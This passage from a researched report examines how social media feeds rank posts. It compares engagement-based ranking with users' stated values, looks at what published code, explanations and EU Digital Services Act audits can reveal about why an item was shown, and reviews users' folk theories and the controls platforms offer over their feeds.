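For each participant, this gives several rankings of the same 19 values, such as by how much they matter to her, how common they are in posts from accounts she follows, and how strongly X promotes them. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 if the order is the same to −1 if it is exactly reversed, with values around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between people's own values and the posts of accounts they followed was +0.30, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation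 between their values and what X promoted was −0.15, which is weak, but a system that had learned what people care about should have produced a positive correlation.

The party difference appears when the same measure is applied to what X promoted and to what people did:

| Rank correlation with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
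| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

In a second round of data collection, the figure for promoted posts was again about −0.20 for Democrats but +0.04 for Republicans. X's ranking may therefore conflict with Democrats' values and be roughly neutral towards Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies, which X weighted heavily, explain much of this, because Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. There is little direct evidence for this step. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If their figure of 6.8% for the share of replies refers to these interactions, about 65 were replies.

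A simpler possible explanation is that X promotes much the same values to everyone, whatever each person has replied to. It tended to promote posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts expressing care for others. The promotion figures appear to be averages over all users. If they are, promoting the same values to everyone could produce the negative correlation, and the gap between the parties would follow if Republicans care more about tradition and security. The feed would still not match people's values, but the mismatch would not show that the woman's quarrel about bicycles had influenced her feed.

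Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper doesn't show this. More than nine in ten of the recorded actions were likes and reposts, and these went mostly to posts that matched people's values. In the same article, Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, says more carefully that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry. On this evidence, a like or a repost is a fairly good sign of what someone values, but a reply indicates little.

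### Feeds built from what people say

If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, a platform could rank by stated preferences instead. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. But people open a feed for more than their values, and someone who cares most about kindness may still want the football scores. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't on its own show that the engagement ranking fails to reflect what users want.

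Milli and colleagues tried ranking tweets by whether people said they wanted more like them. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking, and were less partisan and less hostile.

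However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents were about as common as before. These feeds also did not differ significantly from Twitter's ranking in how they made people feel about either party.

Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so some tied. The researchers first broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweet, the feeds contained much less hostile content and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find polite tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

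Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, let people build whole feeds. They began with a survey of young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them by instinct. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not reacted to the reliable sources any more often.

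The researchers counted participants as having a gap if they reacted to a low-quality type of post but gave that type at most one coin. By this rule, 34 of the 38 people who met the other conditions had a gap. But ten coins across eight posts average only 1.25 each. If the researchers applied the rule post by post, someone who liked all eight about equally could have counted as wanting to avoid some of them. The instructions also asked for instinct in one task and deliberation in the other, so some difference was almost certain. The researchers also excluded the four people without a gap before the interviews. The study is therefore better evidence about how people reason than about how common such gaps are.

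The analysis included 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, who completed the interviews. Each chose one of three imaginary users, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into a good feed for that person. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than random feeds did, and had more reliable sources near the top. Most participants preferred their own version, and one called the engagement ranking a "war zone".

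Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them decided to think like a social media company and keep the user on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they picked eye-catching posts. A platform that ranked posts by the choices of people like the second pair would repeat their mistakes.

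Other participants faced conflicts that no single score would settle. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to make the two parties angrier with each other. Another had once liked a conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of them, the same problem as with the angry reply. One doubted that people have fixed preferences, since they might feel liberal on some days and something else on others.

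Participants built feeds with about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, whereas the Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues had mostly screened out views from the other side. This may be partly because the set of 15 posts was deliberately politically mixed. People may also want more balance for an imaginary 18-year-old than for themselves. When 404 Media asked Ziv Epstein whether feeds based on values might cut people off from one another, he called the prospect "very scary", but guessed that many people do care about seeing a range of views.

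### The case for engagement

#### Survey answers flatter the person who gives them

People can say they want documentaries without spending two hours watching one. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often trust choices over answers for reasons like this. Answers may not predict what people do, and people may give the answer they think the researcher hopes for.

Research on feeds gives some support to the worry that people give more respectable answers when somebody is listening. Twitter users who filled in a questionnaire wanted fewer tweets from the other political side, while young adults who spent an hour on a video call with a researcher talked about fairness, and one put Fox News next to CNN so that an imaginary user would see both. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the researcher's presence may not explain the difference.

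A wish to look good can't fully explain the Twitter users' answers, however. It would have led them to reject tweets attacking their opponents as readily as tweets attacking their own side, but they kept the attacks on their opponents. This suggests that many of them were answering honestly.

The objection shows that stated preferences are not the same as reflective ones, and that a platform shouldn't simply rank by survey answers. But it doesn't make engagement a more reliable sign of what users want. Knowing that the woman exaggerates her interest in the Aral Sea doesn't help us work out whether she wanted the video about brain tumours.

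#### People who regret their time will leave

Companies also watch whether users come back over months, which could help them correct errors in the short-term measures. If the cliffhangers leave the woman feeling worse, she should eventually use Instagram less, and a company that cares about retention would notice and reverse the change.

In the two-self model, a user stops opening the app only when a session is worth less than nothing to her, so her continued use shows only that the value is not negative. In the baking example, she stays whether a session is worth 5.5, 4 or 1. Retention across millions of users is more informative, because people have different alternatives. A fall in value from 4 to 1 would push some of them below zero and lower retention a little. But the company would notice the drop late and might never link it to the change that caused it, given how hard Netflix's engineers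 find it to optimise retention directly.

The model also assumes that users are fairly good at knowing what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who opens the app out of habit at every bus stop isn't making that calculation, and may keep doing it for years even though it leaves them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out such habits, and the way past use of an addictive product changes what people get from it later.

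Because platforms test how their ranking affects retention, Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious than the chronological ones. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27 SD, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. If testing for retention had helped Twitter's users by 2023, it had not removed the extra anger.

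According to the same paper, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. So a company that cares about retention has a reason to use surveys, and companies that rank by short-term engagement alone are probably missing something that matters even to their own business.

#### Personalised ranking helps people find things

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyses a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) identifies the retailer as Wayfair, which sells furniture. Customers who saw products in an order chosen for them searched more and bought more than customers who saw the bestsellers first.

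More sales alone would prove little, since the retailer could have been steering people towards high-margin products. Donnelly and colleagues used a model of how customers search to work out what the ranking was optimised for, and found that it gave some weight to profit. Even so, personalisation substantially raised consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Surplus is still inferred from behaviour, but someone who spends $600 on a sofa has usually thought about it, so her revealed and reflective preferences are more likely to agree than when she idly scrolls through a feed.

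Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, estimated how much its recommendations add to viewing. They fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of about two million American members over 35 days in early 2025, and used it to estimate what would happen under other recommendation methods. The chance that a member watches anything on a given day would fall by 4% with a standard version of the technique Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random. The older technique and the most-popular list would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles.

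These are estimates from a model, but the researchers checked it against an experiment. Netflix had made certain types of title more or less prominent for different groups of about a million members each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch.

The study also addresses whether people watch whatever Netflix puts in front of them. People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average member who isn't. About 51% of this difference arises because Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it. Another 42% arises because the recommendation has a larger effect on those people than it would have on others. Only about 7% is the effect that recommending the title would have had on anyone.

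Netflix's system matches titles to the tastes that each person's viewing reveals. Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly decline to make precise claims about whether members are better off as a result. They measure success by engagement, so their study can't also show that engagement is the right measure. A member who watched a fourth episode at one in the morning and regretted it counts the same as one who discovered her favourite film.

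Shoppers and Netflix members also see several options at once and pick one. A short-video feed chooses each video, and users decide only whether to keep watching. They have less chance to reflect on what they want, so evidence of benefit to people choosing sofas or films is weaker support for ranking Reels by engagement than for ranking a shop's products that way.

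## What can be known about why an item was shown

The woman on the bus may well wonder why Instagram showed her a video about sourdough. Many platforms have a button for this, with a name like "why am I seeing this?", but the question could mean any of four things:

- Which data did the platform use?
- What in those data put this item above the others?
- What would have had to be different for something else to appear?
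- What is the system built to achieve?

The explanation "You watch baking videos" may accurately describe a user's data, but if she also watches dog videos, it doesn't explain why Instagram showed her a bread video instead of a dog video. "We show you what we expect you to watch" describes the system's aim, which applies equally to every video in the feed.

### Which data the platform used

People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the large platforms let users download much of their history. Published code reveals types of data users might not think of. X's notes from May 2026 list the user's IP address, the topics she follows, which accounts follow her back, and the posts X has already shown her, as well as her likes, replies and other actions.

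Neither the download nor the code shows how the model used this information. JOPR found that X combines recent actions with a learned list of numbers for each user. X could send her this list, but she couldn't interpret it. An engineer at the company can look up everything the model received for a single request if the company kept the logs.

### What put the item above the others

Suppose the woman is back on X, where the stranger's post about bicycles outscored her friend's puppy photo by 0.158 to 0.150 under the August weights. About 0.15 of the bicycle post's score came from the predicted chance that she would reply. An engineer with the logs could quickly see this, but the woman and outside researchers can't, because they don't have the predictions for her or for the posts that ranked lower.

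The engineer would have more trouble explaining why the model put the chance of a reply at 4%. That figure comes from a neural network trained on the past behaviour of millions of people. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) quotes the view that even those who train such systems "cannot offer detailed or complete explanations about them". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said of X's newest system that as more of the ranking moves into neural networks, X's own engineers also become less able to see how it works.

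Engineers can still probe the model by deleting some of her past actions and running it again. Suppose she has replied to 30 posts about traffic. Deleting any one reply lowers the prediction from 4% to 3.9%, but deleting all 30 lowers it to 1%. Together the replies explain most of the prediction, but no single reply explains much of it, so a one-line label that cites only one of them leaves out most of the explanation.

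### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the item's score, and plausible if it satisfies the reader. Explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful, because the platform has thousands of facts about each user, and a few of them will seem to explain almost any item. One can test an explanation's faithfulness by removing whatever it mentions from the system's input and ranking the items again. If the order stays the same, the explanation was at best incomplete.

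Netflix's "because you watched" labels explain its suggestions fairly well. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that Netflix computed a list of similar titles for each film, the same for all members, and built the row from that list. A member who hadn't watched the film wouldn't have had the row. But Netflix also personalised which of these rows each member got and which titles went into them, and the label doesn't explain either choice.

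A label on a social feed can pass the test and still mislead. Suppose the woman asks why she is seeing the bicycle post, and the answer is "you've commented on posts about cycling". This is faithful about the data, because the post would have ranked lower without those comments. But she will probably take it to mean that the platform has noticed an interest in cycling. In fact, the chance that she would reply raised the post's score, and her replies have all been angry. "We think you may reply to this" would be more faithful, but a company probably wouldn't print that under a post.

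Researchers can most easily check a platform's explanation for showing an item when they already know the true reason. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook ads and aimed them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then compared the explanations with the targeting they had chosen. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an ad used several targeting attributes, Facebook tended to show only one, apparently the most common. An advertiser targeting a sensitive interest could therefore hide it by adding an attribute that applied to nearly everyone. Facebook has since revised these explanations, so the findings describe an earlier version.

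Outsiders can use scripted accounts to identify some false explanations, but not to find the true reason for a recommendation. If an account has never commented on anything, a label that attributes a recommendation to its comments is false. But when the label refers to something the account did, only someone who can rerun the ranking can tell whether that action affected the recommendation.

In August 2026, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said users could give any large language model X's published code and their own account data, and ask what affects the visibility of their posts, according to Social Media Today. The chatbot can't run X's live model, so it can't determine any of the probabilities that model assigned. Its explanation will fit the code and sound plausible, but that doesn't show it is correct.

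X also began testing a better tool that month, a download that lists the labels X has put on a user's posts or account that might limit their visibility. Each label records something X actually did. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*, an article on a German technology site, that only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it. The download helps users who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't explain why someone was shown a particular post.

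### What would have changed the result

The puppy photo lost narrowly to the bicycles, so any one of several small changes would have reversed the result. The photo would have won if the model had estimated her chance of replying to the stranger at 3.7% instead of 4%, or her chance of liking the photo at 12% instead of 10%. It would also have won if X had weighted a like at 0.708, as it later did, instead of 0.5. All three explanations are correct, so a company that would rather discuss its users' behaviour than its own settings can truthfully give either of the first two.

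The woman can't easily run the experiment herself. If she ignores three posts about bicycles and gets fewer the next day, perhaps people posted less about them. Researchers avoid this problem by using pairs of scripted accounts that differ in only one respect, such as whether they like videos of a certain kind. This shows what affects recommendations to such accounts on average, not why a particular person got a particular video. The results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app reproduced poorly and that their findings held only for a short time.

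Users' own exported data provide evidence closer to the individual case. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used the histories of real TikTok users to check whether each video resembled something the person had engaged with earlier. They counted the videos that did as exploiting a known interest and the rest as exploring for new ones. They applied the same procedure to automated accounts for comparison. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos users received drew on their known interests.

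That leaves at least half of the videos without an explanation of this kind. Some may have had one that the researchers couldn't see, since they note that their list of features for judging whether two videos are related is incomplete. The explanations they did find are also uncertain. A video can resemble what someone liked last week but have been shown to her because it was popular nationwide. An export includes only the videos TikTok showed, not the candidates it passed over, so researchers can't tell from it which reason was decisive.

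Vombatkere and colleagues argue that their framework could generate detailed explanations for users. These explanations would be plausible, and some would probably be faithful, but only TikTok could check which ones, because its engineers can change one input, leave everything else alone and see whether the video is still recommended.

### What the system is built to achieve

Outsiders can learn more about a system's aim than about any single result, because the aim is the same for everyone. The best public evidence of X's aim is its weights, which show roughly how much the company wants each kind of behaviour. Outsiders would need the records of X's experiments to learn why it chose those weights.

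Published source code may not show everything a system favours. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that any preference for right-wing content is now in the trained model and no longer in the source code. On this account, the model learned to favour posts that draw many reactions, as populist posts do. The commentary doesn't prove this happened, but a reader who finds no political rule in the code still can't conclude that the feed is neutral.

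Small services have gone much further in showing users what their feeds are designed to promote. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, has a panel that shows the whole pipeline. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report more than 60,000 daily users. Users can set how much of the feed comes from followed accounts or popular posts and how strongly the ranking favours engaging or constructive posts, and they can see what changes when they move a slider. But the "engaging" score is a prediction of whether the user will like, share or comment, so the panel can't show why one post scored higher than another.

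### Why published code doesn't explain one item

Outsiders can't use the code Twitter released in 2023 to work out what users would probably be shown, although Twitter presented it as a way to do so. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the code contains the procedure for training a model, but the model learns how to rank tweets from records of what users did. Twitter couldn't publish the records or the trained models without violating its users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside could run the system on a real user and a real tweet.

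Narayanan thought the data mattered much more than the code. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained with the same algorithm on different data. If a site whose members talked only about chess used X's code to train a model, the model would work well for chess players and be useless for anyone else.

X's releases in 2026 have varied in what they include:

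| Release | Weight values | Trained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes, in a separate file | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | Small demonstration model | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | Not the live model | No |

In January, X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons". Readers could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted, but not by how much. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, told Engadget that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model they needed to run it on.

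The May release partly addressed this complaint by including a working model of about 3 gigabytes, which lets outsiders run the whole process. But the model has only two layers, and its predictions differ from those of the model behind the real feed. Somebody who ran the woman's history through it would learn only what the demonstration model predicts for her.

X published the weights in August, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also records. *What's missing*, a guide to the code, has the most detailed list of what was still absent. The guide is unsigned, which makes it a weaker source than X's own notes. It lists the live model's trained numbers, the prompts for the AI that classifies posts, the ad auction, the way X builds each user's action history, and several severity cutoffs, which X had replaced with 9.99. Neither the guide nor X's notes from May mention training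 data among the published files.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, have made the most systematic attempt to find out how far published code can take an outsider. They examined the version that X released in 2025, which had about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards, following each decision to whatever produced it, until they reached either an answer or something X hadn't published. They then sorted the parts into four classes:

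- The code and its settings are both public, as with the formula that puts X's reputation score on a scale from 0 to 100.
- The code is public, but X can change the settings elsewhere. One example is the 0.75 by which the system multiplies the scores of posts from strangers.
- The code shows only that it calls another service and what comes back. This is how Grok, the language model, adds its annotations to posts.
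- The code contains only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

They found 13 dead ends in the code that was in use. The parts that filter and rank posts fell mostly into the two least open classes. X's 2026 system is different, so the count of 13 doesn't carry over, but settings that X can change elsewhere matter for any release. The 0.75 in the published code is a default. X may use another number on its servers, which would change the bicycle post's score.

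Bekavac and Mayer also found that the 2025 release still contained unused code from 2023, including 36 references to parameters that also seemed to be unused. A blogger or chatbot that read only this code could confidently explain a user's feed using rules that X had dropped.

All this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to release the entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with what runs on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Unnamed researchers saw the ranking code before the August release, but they couldn't confirm from reading it what X's servers run. Even if the published code matched the code on the servers exactly, that wouldn't reveal whether the woman was in a test group with different weights that morning.

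### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommender systems, but not each result. Under Article 27, an online platform's terms and conditions must set out the system's main parameters in plain language. They must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and how users can influence the parameters. Trattner (2026) notes in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that if a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to reach the choice directly. A platform can comply without publishing the numerical weights of its criteria.

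Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. A chronological feed would qualify, and it would fully answer the woman's question, since it shows recent posts from accounts she follows. It wouldn't explain why items appear in the ranked feed, which she would probably keep using.

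According to Bekavac and Mayer, platforms mostly comply through documentation, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. How informative the documentation is depends on what counts as a main parameter. A parameter described as "your activity on the platform" would cover nearly all of X's sixty or so predictions, and would apply equally to Instagram and TikTok.

Independent auditors must check the compliance of very large platforms every year. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* explains that they can demand access to IT systems, testing environments, staff and personal data, and ask the company for help and explanations. Only the European Commission has comparable powers. An auditor could therefore test a label by removing the fact it mentions and checking whether the ranking changes.

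The first reports, published at the end of 2024, were less ambitious. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three consultancies, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They brought the habits of financial auditing with them. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports and found unjustified gaps. He also found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or assess the wider risks of recommender systems. But he credited the reports with some useful disclosures, including the benchmarks platforms had set for their own compliance.

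Platforms and auditors were also inconsistent in how they defined key terms and judged the performance of recommender systems, according to Chapman's summary for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compared this to financial auditing without standard procedures or definitions, where the result depends on which firm does the work. If one auditor accepts "your activity" as a main parameter and another insists on knowing which activity, two equally vague platforms can get opposite verdicts. A pass in these audits is therefore weak evidence that a platform's explanations are accurate, and even weaker evidence that any one label is.

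Researchers may eventually learn more. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks. It doesn't mention source code, though Bekavac and Mayer point out that it doesn't exclude it. Regulators can already require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their systems.

### Whether disclosure would help people game the system

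Companies often say that they can't reveal more because spammers would exploit the information. For safety filters, this is a serious concern. Mick found a rule in X's code, built but switched off, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. A spammer who knew the rule and had a post with 80 reposts and 1,000 likes could get under the limit by buying 200 more likes. Twitter held back most of the training code for its safety classifiers in 2023 for this reason, and X's blanked-out cutoffs may have the same purpose.

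The worry about gaming is much less convincing for weights. The political parties that turned angrier after Facebook's 2018 change didn't need the formula, because they could see which of their posts did well. Knowing that a reply has ten times the weight of a like also doesn't teach anyone how to get replies, beyond what professional posters already know. In August, X published the numbers it had withheld in January on security grounds, so it evidently decided the risk was acceptable. When people wrote posts to fish for replies, X built labels to remove the benefit.

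Narayanan similarly argued in 2023 that gaming is not in principle a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect it and make their systems harder to exploit. He added that this is difficult in practice for a company that has laid off so many engineers. He also said it was too early to tell whether Twitter's release would make gaming easier, and X has since published no figures that would settle the question.

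An explanation given only to the person who saw an item carries less risk than a published cutoff. Telling the woman that her replies to posts about traffic raised the bicycle post reveals information about her own replies, which she already knew about. A spammer could collect such explanations through thousands of fake accounts, but he can already use those accounts to see which posts get through. Disclosure to auditors and vetted researchers carries even less risk, since they can examine the cutoffs under confidentiality. They could test a thousand labels for faithfulness and publish only the share that passed.

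## What users believe about their feeds and what their controls do

The woman on the bus can't find out why X put the stranger's post about bicycles above her friend's puppy photo, so she will probably guess. She may think that X shows the post to everybody, or that her phone overheard her complaining about traffic. Researchers call such a guess a folk theory, a user's own informal account of how a feed works. To form one, she needs some algorithm awareness, which means knowing that software selects and orders the posts.

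### Who knows that software picks the posts

In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published interviews with 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom didn't know that Facebook filtered their feeds. The researchers showed participants all their friends' posts alongside the ones Facebook had selected. Some participants were upset because they had blamed their friends for the missing posts. The paper's title quotes one who "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to" a friend whose posts Facebook had left out. The interviews show that people who don't know about the filtering may attribute its effects to other people's feelings, but a sample of 40 can't show how common this was.

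In a follow-up the next year, Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories. One was that Facebook shows more posts from people you interact with, which was broadly right. Another was that the selection is random.

Surveys of whole populations give a better idea of how common different beliefs are, though the best-known ones are old. The Pew Research Center found in 2018 that 53% of American Facebook users said they didn't understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Only 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over it. In a Norwegian survey that Gran, Booth and Bucher published in 2021, 61% of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so someone with a confident but wrong theory would count as aware. Both surveys also predate the controls platforms introduced in 2025 and 2026 with the word "algorithm" on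 a button.

### Acting on a wrong theory

On X, a predicted reply raises a post's score. Suppose the woman believes that X treats an angry reply as a complaint, and she tells the stranger that his idea is stupid so that she will see less of him. She may see more posts like his instead. Epstein and colleagues suspected that such replies were pulling people's feeds away from their values. Pressing "not interested" would have been a better protest, because a predicted press of that button lowers a post's score.

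Likes can mislead in a similar way. When Meta described its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, it mentioned users who like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Someone may, for example, like a cousin's holiday photos out of politeness without wanting to see more of them.

Other users' theories are more sensible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites earlier research in which users who wanted to avoid certain posts liked other things to try to crowd them out. This could work because a feed has limited space, but it is slow, and users can't easily tell whether it is working.

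People also try to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Thirty-two said they had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. The sample isn't representative, but the behaviour is evidently not rare. Some users who believe that platforms suppress posts by marginalised groups organise campaigns to like and share those posts.

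Fedorova and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when such a campaign would succeed. In a simple version, 90 readers each give a thriller a rating of 1, and 10 others each give a poetry book the same rating. The system can't learn every taste, so it keeps only patterns whose strength, measured by a quantity called a singular value, is above a cut-off. When two groups have nothing in common, as here, each group's singular value is the square root of its size, or about 9.5 for the thriller readers and 3.2 for the poetry readers. If the cut-off is 4, the system doesn't learn the taste for poetry and recommends the thriller to everyone.

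Now 40 thriller readers help by also rating the poetry book 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.6, and the system starts recommending poetry to the 10 people who want it. The helpers still get thrillers because they rated those higher. If they had rated the poetry above 1, the system would have wrongly classified them as poetry lovers.

The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. Recommendations improved for readers of niche books and barely got worse overall. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit that large a share.

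The campaigners see themselves as resisting the algorithm, but they do it by engaging more, which in this model also benefits a platform that sells advertising. The woman's angry reply gives X more engagement too, but unlike the poetry campaign, it works against her own aim.

### Understanding without control, and control without understanding

Correcting the woman's theory would help her choose between the buttons she has, but it wouldn't give her new ones. Someone who has read all of X's August code knows that a reply had a weight of 5, but has no more control over the formula than other users and can't set that weight to zero for their own feed.

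It is just as common for a control to work when the user misunderstands the feed. A man who switches to a chronological feed gets one, even if he believes that the ranked feed was run by people in an office reading his messages.

People who say in a survey that they feel in control of their feed may have controls that work, or they may only believe the controls work. To find out whether a control works, researchers have to compare the feeds of people who used it with those of similar people who didn't.

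### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, published such a comparison in 2022. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video on YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the viewer's history. In a comparison group, it sent nothing.

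The extension recorded more than 500 million recommendations. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to label the rest. Mozilla could then count how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those a person had rejected.

| What the button sent | Reduction in similar recommendations | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
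| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about their design, because someone who rejects one video about tanks may still want news about a war. But a person who presses "not interested" and still gets 89 of the 100 similar videos will reasonably conclude that the button is broken, unless YouTube explains that it applies to little more than the one video.

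The volunteers installed an extension for people with complaints about YouTube, so their viewing may have been unusual. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the buttons fair. The results are four years old, and YouTube may have changed what the buttons do.

### The controls of 2025 and 2026

Since then, several platforms have begun letting users name the topics they want. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows users the interests that the software has inferred from their behaviour and lets them add or remove some. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes it as starting with Reels and extending to Explore, the page for discovering new accounts. Instagram brought it to the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users still couldn't use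 it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. To see more of those posts, they have to leave the ranked feed for the separate "following" one.

In October 2026 Facebook added its own version, a chatbot prompt where users can type what they want in their own words, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook also began asking follow-up questions when someone marks a post "interested" or "not interested". These could help with the problem Mozilla found, since users can explain whether they object to the topic, the person or the tone.

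On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can adjust their feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as podcasts. The change lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Posts that appear because of the request are labelled as such, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, and anyone who reposts the request asks for the same change. Few people would want to ask publicly for fewer posts about miscarriage or debt. In June Threads added a private version, "Your Algo", with requests that last one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026).

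TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters. Trattner notes that TikTok explicitly tells users its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

Companies have a commercial reason to offer these controls, because a feed that suits people better should hold their attention for longer. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* also points out this motive. It is no reason to distrust the controls when a user asks for more of something, but the company may be less willing to honour a request that would make her use the app less.

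Outsiders know little about how well the controls work. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic, and the first clip that Reels showed afterwards had that tag but showed freestyle skiing. One clip can't establish much, but it suggests two ways a control can fail. The request may not affect the ranking, or it may affect the ranking but the system may misidentify what is in the video.

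Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook). Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* reports that Moy found nine common types of control, which were limited and varied widely between platforms. Moy also wrote that there is little understanding of how platforms label content or how the tools alter feeds. The review covered what the platforms offer, so it can't show how many teenagers use the controls or what happens when they do.

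### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner, who researches news recommender systems, imagines a woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the woman reads and watches everything she can find about it. The test results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. She can now tell the platform to stop showing it. Trattner asks what should happen if the woman later behaves as though she were still interested.

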